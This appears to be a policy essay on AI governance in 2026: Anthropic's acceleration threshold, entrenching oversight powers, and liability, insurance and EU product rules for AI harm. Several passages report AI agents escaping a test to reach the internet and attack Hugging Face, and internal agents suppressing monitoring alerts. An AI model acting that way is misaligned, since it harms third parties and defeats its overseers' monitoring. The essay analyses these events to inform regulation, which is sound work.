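On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It relied on a criterion that requires it to "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. The threshold can also be met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. In the policy's example, ordinary progress is a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain.

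Anthropic based its finding on future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains why the two statements are compatible and why a forecast is a sensible trigger. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic has admitted that it once recognised an acceleration only after it had happened. But readers can't check the reasoning behind the forecast, because the filing doesn't identify the future models, the expected speed-up or the date, and METR lists forecasts among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept out of METR's own assessment.

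The threshold was also changing as Anthropic approached it. Version 3.4, effective on 8 July, clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. METR thinks the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculates that the figures in Anthropic's private August report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the company was still below the threshold.

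Nothing suggests that Anthropic redefined the threshold to avoid crossing it, and four months later the company declared that it had. Still, when the measured value is within 2% of the limit, a small change in definition can decide the result, so that is a poor time for a company to change the definition alone.

Anthropic now faces much lighter requirements when it crosses the line. In version 2.2, a "dramatic acceleration" in progress required at least enough security to stop state-level thieves, and probably more. Version 3.4 calls for ambitious security research, central logs of AI development with automated checks, systematic alignment assessments and better internal testing that attacks the company's own safeguards. These measures are useful, and some are under way, but none requires Anthropic to stop anything. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met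 its goal on internal attacks in October, ahead of its January deadline.

Anthropic's defenders can argue that the company was more willing to admit crossing the threshold because doing so required less of it. They are probably right, but so are critics who
say the admission changed little. This is a good argument for having a company report that it has reached a threshold and having somebody else decide what it must do next.

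### Whether the power to correct should be beyond amendment

If people can amend the rules for correction, they can also abolish them. Popper would forbid even a large majority to abolish the means of dismissing a government, while Hanazawa would allow abolition but make it extremely difficult. The same choice arises for the power to inspect or stop an AI system.

Popper's side argues more simply that a government or company that benefits from an AI system may be able to abolish oversight just when oversight would expose it, and that no later majority could then undo the mistake by ordinary means. Germany's constitution contains a ban of this kind, on amendments to its basic democratic principles.

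Someone has to decide whether an amendment violates such a ban. India's Supreme Court can strike down constitutional amendments that damage the constitution's "basic structure", under a doctrine the court developed itself. In 2015 it used the doctrine against an amendment that would have given politicians a share in appointing judges. The court may have been protecting its independence, as it said, but it was also ruling on who would control its own membership. An AI regulator that ruled on amendments to its own powers would have the same conflict of interest, so a court that doesn't run the regime should decide instead.

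Lock-in can also preserve mistakes. If California had put the 10^26 threshold in its constitution in 2025, changing it would now require a statewide vote. A permanent shutdown power could remain in force even after officials were found to be using it against companies they disliked. Even if a power is protected, a legislature can disable it without amending anything by refusing to pay the staff who use it.

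California already takes a middle course with the privacy law its voters approved in 2020. The Legislature may amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose, and opponents can ask a court to strike down an amendment that doesn't. Sweden slows changes to its constitution by requiring two votes of parliament with a general election in between.

Delaying amendments to basic safeguards suits AI better than banning them completely. A regime could let officials update thresholds and reporting forms within months, but require two votes separated by an election to abolish outside inspection, the power to stop a system or the right to complain. The delay gives the public time to notice a proposed change, and a later generation can still replace a failed institution. The hospital could do this on a small scale by requiring its health regulator's consent before the board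 removes the nurse's power to switch off the model.

### How to tell whether a regime has learned

A regime can revise its rules constantly without learning anything. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) propose a "revision test" that distinguishes a change in how an institution responds from a commitment it repeats. They pair it with a "feedback condition", which requires that the consequences for the public have some way to reach the people who make decisions.

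In North Carolina, state agencies must tell people who may be affected by AI that they are using it, but the document that sets this requirement creates no enforceable right, so a person who never gets the notice cannot use the document to demand one. A second document that only promised better notice would fail the revision test. It would pass if it let people complain to an office with the power to correct a decision.

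California's record since 2024 is mixed:

| Date | Event | Did the state's response change? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and asks experts for advice | No |
| September 2025 | SB 53 becomes law | Yes; developers must publish frameworks and report some incidents |
| 9 September 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405 become law | In part; the state will register and credential auditors, but no developer has to hire one |
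| 18 September 2026 | Executive order | Slightly; some deadlines move forward, and experts get more questions |
| 18 November 2026 | Experts' recommendations | Not until legislators or agencies adopt them |

The experts reported in June 2025, the year after the veto, and Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to their work. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement but created new duties. Legislators also changed the threshold for a catastrophe. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft gives a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the human toll to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

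The July attack should have tested whether the state could learn again. *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, which is reasonable when nobody knows which risks will matter most. But according to state officials, the attack fell outside the law's reporting duty, so developers must mainly report the kinds of failure that legislators had already imagined. The state government still learned of the attack through company statements and the press.

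A practical way to apply the revision test is to check how the new rules would handle a known failure. When OpenAI's staff saw in May that agents had reached the internet, the company had no clear duty under SB 53 to tell the state. It would still have no clear duty to do so if staff saw the same thing today, despite two new laws, an executive order and a set of recommendations.

Passing the test doesn't show that a change is an improvement. Anthropic's version 3.0 would pass because it altered what the company will do at a threshold, yet many of its readers think it made things worse. A regulator also shouldn't fail the test for reviewing a rule carefully and keeping it. Replaying the failure helps with both problems by showing whether the new response would have reduced the harm. By the time any bill passed in 2027 takes effect, California should be able to name the official who would hear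 about the agents in May and say what that official could do before July.

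## Liability and insurance for harm

The hospital has retrained its triage model and amended its rules, but the woman who had a heart attack in the waiting room still has medical bills and can't go back to work. Liability law determines whether someone else has to compensate her. It also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, since they will usually spend something to avoid accidents they expect to pay for.

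A rule can compensate victims without deterring carelessness, or deter it without compensating anyone. A public fund could pay an injured patient's bills without making any developer more careful, while a fine paid to the state could make developers more careful but leave the patient with nothing. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics, that when injurers and victims both affect the risk, no ordinary liability rule gives both of them ideal incentives. Making injurers pay the state while victims bear their own losses would do so, but few people would vote for such a system, so real systems accept weaker incentives in order to compensate victims.

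### What the patient would have to prove

The patient always has to prove her injury. What else she has to prove depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the patient must prove | What the developer can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | It tested the model as carefully as anyone could expect |
| Product liability | The model was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The model was as safe as people are entitled to expect |
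| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused her injury | Something else caused it |

Lawyers often call product liability strict because the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but proving a defect can take much the same evidence as proving carelessness. In many American states, someone who challenges a product's design has to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. A patient harmed by a medical model might do so by showing that the developer could have trained it on more records of older women.

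American courts apply full strict liability mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for treating frontier AI development the same way, because it can put other people at great risk even when developers are careful. The argument fits the July attack on Hugging Face much better than it fits a scoring program in an emergency department. However, courts apply the rule to uncommon activities, and using AI is now very common. Training a frontier model is uncommon, so a court could apply strict liability to the few companies that do it without applying it to every hospital that uses AI.

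### How much care each rule produces

Suppose the hospital can pay a doctor to double-check the model's placements. The figures are invented.

| Yearly spending on checks | Chance of a $1 million injury | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $30,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| $60,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $80,000 |

In Shavell's notation, the best level of care *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and *h* is the harm. In this example, the best level is $30,000. Under strict liability, the hospital pays for both the checks and the injuries, so it spends $30,000 to minimise its total cost. Under negligence, a court that sets the standard of care at $30,000 makes the hospital pay for injuries only if it spends less. Spending nothing would cost the hospital an expected $100,000, so it again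 spends $30,000.

In theory, then, negligence and strict liability produce the same care. But under negligence, a court has to work out the right amount of checking and find out how much the hospital did. That is hard for AI because developers and doctors have few settled standards for a judge to apply. A court also can't require a precaution it can't observe, such as engineers reading their monitoring alerts attentively. Strict liability rewards any precaution that prevents harm, even if a court can't observe it.

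The rules also affect how often people do something dangerous. Suppose the triage model saves the hospital $50,000 a year. Under negligence, the hospital spends $30,000 on checks, owes nothing for the remaining injuries and keeps the model, even though the checks and injuries together cost $70,000. Under strict liability, it would bear the full $70,000 and drop the model. Similarly, a developer that takes reasonable care over each hazardous test has little reason under negligence to run fewer tests.

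Negligence is also worse than strict liability at compensating victims. If the hospital takes due care and a patient still gets hurt, she bears the loss. But strict liability can make other people careless if they know the developer will always pay. Shavell's solution is to deny compensation to victims who didn't take due care. That would encourage a company to keep its servers secure, but a patient can do almost nothing to make the model safer.

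### When liability needs help from regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules imposed in advance. For frontier AI, some of these favor liability and others favor safety rules.

An advantage of liability over regulation is that it leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know far more about their models than officials do. Liability is also usually cheaper to administer, since courts have to act only when something goes wrong, whereas inspectors have to visit every developer. This second advantage is smaller for frontier models, which only a few companies make.

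The remaining considerations favour regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, and it may never be sued. People who lose money in a cyberattack, for example, may never learn whose agent was responsible.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators know too little and liability deters too weakly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be the main way to govern AI. Weil is replying to three writers who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. How far liability can be relied on depends largely on whether the developer could pay for the worst harm.

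### A harm larger than the company

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $80 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by 0.5% × $50 billion, or $250 million a year, so it is well worth buying.

But the developer can pay only $10 billion before it goes bankrupt. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces its expected liability by 0.5% × $10 billion, or $50 million, so it declines to spend the $80 million. If victims have only a 50% chance of proving their case, the saving falls to $25 million. The developer would need $16 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself if proof were certain, and $32 billion if victims had a 50% chance of proving their case.

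Negligence gives a different result, because a developer that takes the required precaution owes nothing at all for the accidents that still happen.

| What the developer can pay | Chance of proof | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 100% | $250 million | $500 million |
| $50 billion | 50% | $125 million | $250 million |
| $10 billion | 100% | $50 million | $100 million |
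| $10 billion | 50% | $25 million | $50 million |

With $10 billion and certain proof, the developer would buy the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. Negligence loses this advantage if the court doesn't know the precaution exists, or if victims can prove their case only half the time. In the last row, the developer wouldn't buy the precaution under either rule.

A rich company can put itself in the same position by running its most dangerous work through a subsidiary with few assets.

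### Insurance, and what insurers will sell

One remedy is to require developers to insure against the whole loss. In the illustration, a fair premium for $50 billion of cover would be about $500 million a year without the precaution and $250 million with it. The developer would save $250 million on its premium by spending $80 million.

Insurance preserves the developer's incentive to take a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken it. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and the developer will save nothing on premiums by being careful. The developer's incentive would then be weaker than the $50 million it had without insurance. Insurers therefore need access to the same records and test results as auditors.

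*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (Harvard Law School, 2026) describes Weil's proposal to tie the amount of insurance a developer must carry to how dangerous its model's capabilities could be. The developer of a small triage tool would then not have to insure against a cyberwar.

Liability insurance also requires an insurer willing to sell it. American nuclear power offers a precedent. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident the operators of all the country's reactors contribute to a shared pool, bringing the total to about $16 billion. That is less than a third of the harm in the illustration, and creating this arrangement took a federal law. A pool of AI developers would have far fewer members, though each would have a strong reason to monitor the others.

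The market for AI cover is much smaller than that. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Many ordinary policies don't mention AI, which leaves customers unsure whether they are covered. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest of these clauses excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms.

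Other insurers are selling cover for the risks that these clauses exclude. Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against AI that performs worse than promised, and specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offer liability cover after assessing a customer's system. The hospital could probably insure its triage model because it can count the model's errors. Insurers have no such record for pricing the risk that a model might attack other companies. The hospital should also check whether a renewal has added an AI exclusion to its malpractice policy.

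### Punitive damages for harm that nobody could pay for

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, so that a developer pays for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused.

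In the illustration, suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 10% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and the precaution halves that chance too. The developer can't pay $40 billion of the larger harm, which amounts to an expected $400 million a year (1% × $40 billion). To charge the developer for this through the smaller accidents, a court would add $4 billion to the damages for each one ($400 million ÷ 10%). The precaution would then save the developer $50 million on the catastrophe and $205 million on the smaller accidents (5% × $4.1 billion). The total, $255 million, equals the precaution's value to society.

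The calculation depends on one precaution reducing both dangers. Suppose a $30 million fix halved the number of small accidents but did nothing about the catastrophe. It would save the developer $205 million in liability while preventing only $5 million of expected harm, and it would eliminate accidents that might have served as warnings. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that companies could respond this way. It proposes a formula that gives heavy weight to the correlation between the two risks, but nobody has the data to estimate that correlation for frontier models.

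American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for conduct much worse than carelessness. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and the award in the illustration is 40 times the compensation.

### Regulation and public funds

A regulator could order the developer to take the $80 million precaution, and the order would work however little the developer could pay in damages. But the regulator has to know that the precaution exists. Under strict liability, this developer loses $30 million a year by taking the precaution, so it has a reason not to disclose it. Auditors, staff and rival developers might report it, which is one way that the duties to inspect and report support liability.

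A public compensation fund can pay victims when the company responsible has gone bankrupt or cannot be identified. Whether the fund also makes developers more careful depends on who pays into it and how their fees are set. A fee that rises with risk gives developers a reason to be careful, as an insurance premium does, but a flat fee does not.

Liability can change conduct when somebody prices the risk, and some of the best evidence comes from petrol stations. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. Michigan closed a state fund that had paid to clean up leaks, so station owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Costly leaks fell by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. But these insurers could price the risk because they had seen thousands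 of tanks leak and knew which kinds to worry about.

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Active-duty members of the American armed forces can't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used this difference and found suggestive evidence that hospital care costs 5% less when patients can't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Doctors evidently responded to the threat of a suit mostly by providing extra care that had no visible benefit. AI companies might respond to liability by adding warnings that protect them in court but that users ignore.

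### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats the company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer.

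Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, its failure to do so counts toward finding it defective. The directive's introduction gives the example of a smoke alarm. The patient's lawyer would argue that a triage model is the same kind of product.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the retrained triage model endangers patients whom the old version placed correctly, its developer can't defend itself by showing that the original was sound. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so the developer can correct a fault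 without conceding liability.

A substantially modified system counts as a new product, so an older triage model stays under the 1985 rules until its developer substantially modifies it. This gives the developer another reason not to change the model.

The rules on evidence may help the patient most. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that she can understand, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the model was defective in any of these situations:

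- the developer doesn't disclose the evidence
- the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, such as a legal duty to keep logs
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury

The claimant can also get help if the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how the model works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but if it keeps poor records, it can lose a case it might otherwise have won.

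Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't qualify on their own, so a job applicant rejected by a biased model would have to claim under another law. Hugging Face could not claim for the July attack because it is a company. The hospital would be liable under the directive for a defective model only if it had built or substantially modified the model.

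Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed. Developers of frontier models will probably rely on it often, since they regularly discover unexpected behaviour after release. However, the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control, and a developer that can still update its model remains in control of it.

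### The withdrawn directive and the national laws

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, for fault-based claims, that could have covered some of these cases. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, unless rebutted, that a fault had caused the harm, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. A committee of the Parliament called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The Commission had already announced that it would drop the proposal, and it published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

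The July attack revived the argument over AI liability. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act, and one of the Greens wanted it to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Centre-right members replied that the AI Act is enough, but that act only lets authorities fine a company and gives victims no damages. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

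Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, through which Italy alone has adopted much of what the Commission abandoned. Courts can order disclosure of a system's logs and risk documents. If a company breaches the AI Act, courts presume that the breach caused the harm unless the company shows otherwise. A company can't escape liability merely by showing that its system passed the required assessment. A victim can also ask whether the company has liability insurance, must get an answer within 30 days, and can sue the insurer directly, which is useful if the developer is close to bankruptcy.

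Member states have to write the product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished and includes France and Spain among the states that had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though its government has promised to meet the deadline.

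A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a state has put it into national law. If France is late, a patient in Lyon would have to rely on existing French law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also be able to sue the French state for the delay.

National laws will differ even where the directive aims for uniformity. Finland doesn't allow the defence of undiscoverable defects, and both Finland and Sweden plan to make it easier for claimants to trigger the presumptions. German courts will be able to order evidence from third parties, such as a component supplier, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If the triage company had built its product on another company's model, the patient could seek that supplier's documents without suing it, though the supplier could still refuse to reveal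 trade secrets. The German parliament has also asked the government to consider a privately funded compensation fund.

The United Kingdom still has rules based on the 1985 directive. Its Law Commission proposed extending them to software and AI in October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product* (2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

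California, rather than a victim, brought the most important US case about the July attack. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and deceived the public about its precautions. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that this created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, and describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents.

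California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face. The second may also be worth little, because OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack and a judge would therefore find it hard to identify the profits.

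OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. As of early December, no court had ruled on the claims.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as clean water or safe roads. States have sued whole industries for public nuisance, with mixed results. California's courts largely upheld a claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Those products had already harmed many people over many years. California's case against OpenAI rests more on harm that might happen in the future, which better supports a request for a court order than one for money.

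The state also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The sightings of agents on the internet in May support this claim, although foreseeing an escape is not the same as foreseeing an attack on a particular company. OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own, because a California law in force since January 2026 rules out that defence in civil cases. It can still dispute what was foreseeable and what caused the harm.

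Computer-crime law does not fit the attack well. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people and companies that intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to break into the targets in their test, but there is no public evidence that anyone meant them to break into Hugging Face. Letting the test continue after the warnings looks more like recklessness than intent. The Act also allows victims to sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software, and many people would describe what went wrong as negligent design.

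### Suits over chatbots

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. At least eight other states are also suing, mostly over what ChatGPT told its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's claims include negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and that the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer law. The Florida Attorney General also wants to make Altman personally liable. Personal liability could influence executives even when a fine is too small to affect their company or more than it can pay.

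Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its answers, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came from a trial court.

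### What an audit is worth in court

Under California's new audit law, SB 813, a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its AI model. According to Mondaq, the meaning of this clause is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause could also help plaintiffs, because an auditor's warning that the company ignored would be strong evidence of negligence.

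Supporters of stronger protection can argue that SB 813 makes audits voluntary, so companies need a reason to pay for them. A developer that pays for an audit and learns of a fault it has to fix may be worse off in court than one that never looked. Clear protection would also reward companies for meeting a standard they know in advance, which negligence law seldom provides.

The case against protecting audited developers from liability is that an audit covers only what the auditor examined. If passing an audit gave a developer complete protection, and the audit didn't require the $80 million precaution, the developer would save nothing by taking it. Protection would also give companies much more to gain from their choice of auditor, and SB 813 lets them choose their own.

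A reasonable compromise would let a court presume that the developer took reasonable care, but only if the state chose the auditor, the auditor examined the part of the system that failed, and the developer fixed the faults the auditor found. The victim could still rebut the presumption. Until California chooses the auditors, the present clause is safer, though judges will have to decide what it means.

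### Proof, shared blame and delay

Causation can be hard to prove even when everyone agrees that the model made a mistake. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients with a certain kind of heart attack survive if they go to the front of the queue, and 55 survive if they wait. If the model makes 100 of them wait, 45 die, of whom 30 would have died anyway. The delay killed 15 people, but the chance that it caused any particular death is only one in three. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would reject all 45 families' claims, and the developer would pay for none of the 15 deaths.

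Courts could instead award each family a third of full damages. The total would match the harm, though some families would get money for deaths that the delay didn't cause. Some American states already allow something similar in medical cases, called "loss of chance". It is a good rule for AI systems that make the same small error many times, because somebody can usually estimate the rate.

When several parties contribute to an injury, each can blame the others. The developer may say that the nurse entered the wrong symptoms, while the hospital says that the developer trained the model badly. The EU directive lets the victim recover everything from any manufacturer or other business that is liable under it, and leaves those businesses to divide the cost among themselves. This is fair to the patient, who can't see how they share the work, but it can be hard on a small supplier sued alongside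 a large company that has gone bankrupt. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the difficulty of dividing responsibility between the companies in an AI supply chain.

Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Garcia's case lasted about 15 months and ended without a trial, and a developer might release several models in that time. Delay harms compensation more than it weakens incentives, because a company can start being careful as soon as it expects to pay. A patient who needs money for treatment may prefer a moderate offer now to full damages in four years, so the hospital's table of powers gives the insurer a six-month deadline.

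The best-supported objection to liability is that it makes companies secretive. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, which gives other developers a reason to disclose less. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites the company's admission in October that its internal agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

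A safe harbour for near-miss reports would reduce this problem. Courts can also penalise companies for withholding or destroying evidence. Under the EU's presumptions, a developer that withholds its evidence may lose the case for that reason alone. American courts can draw a similar inference against a company that destroys evidence on purpose, but only if the company had kept the evidence in the first place.
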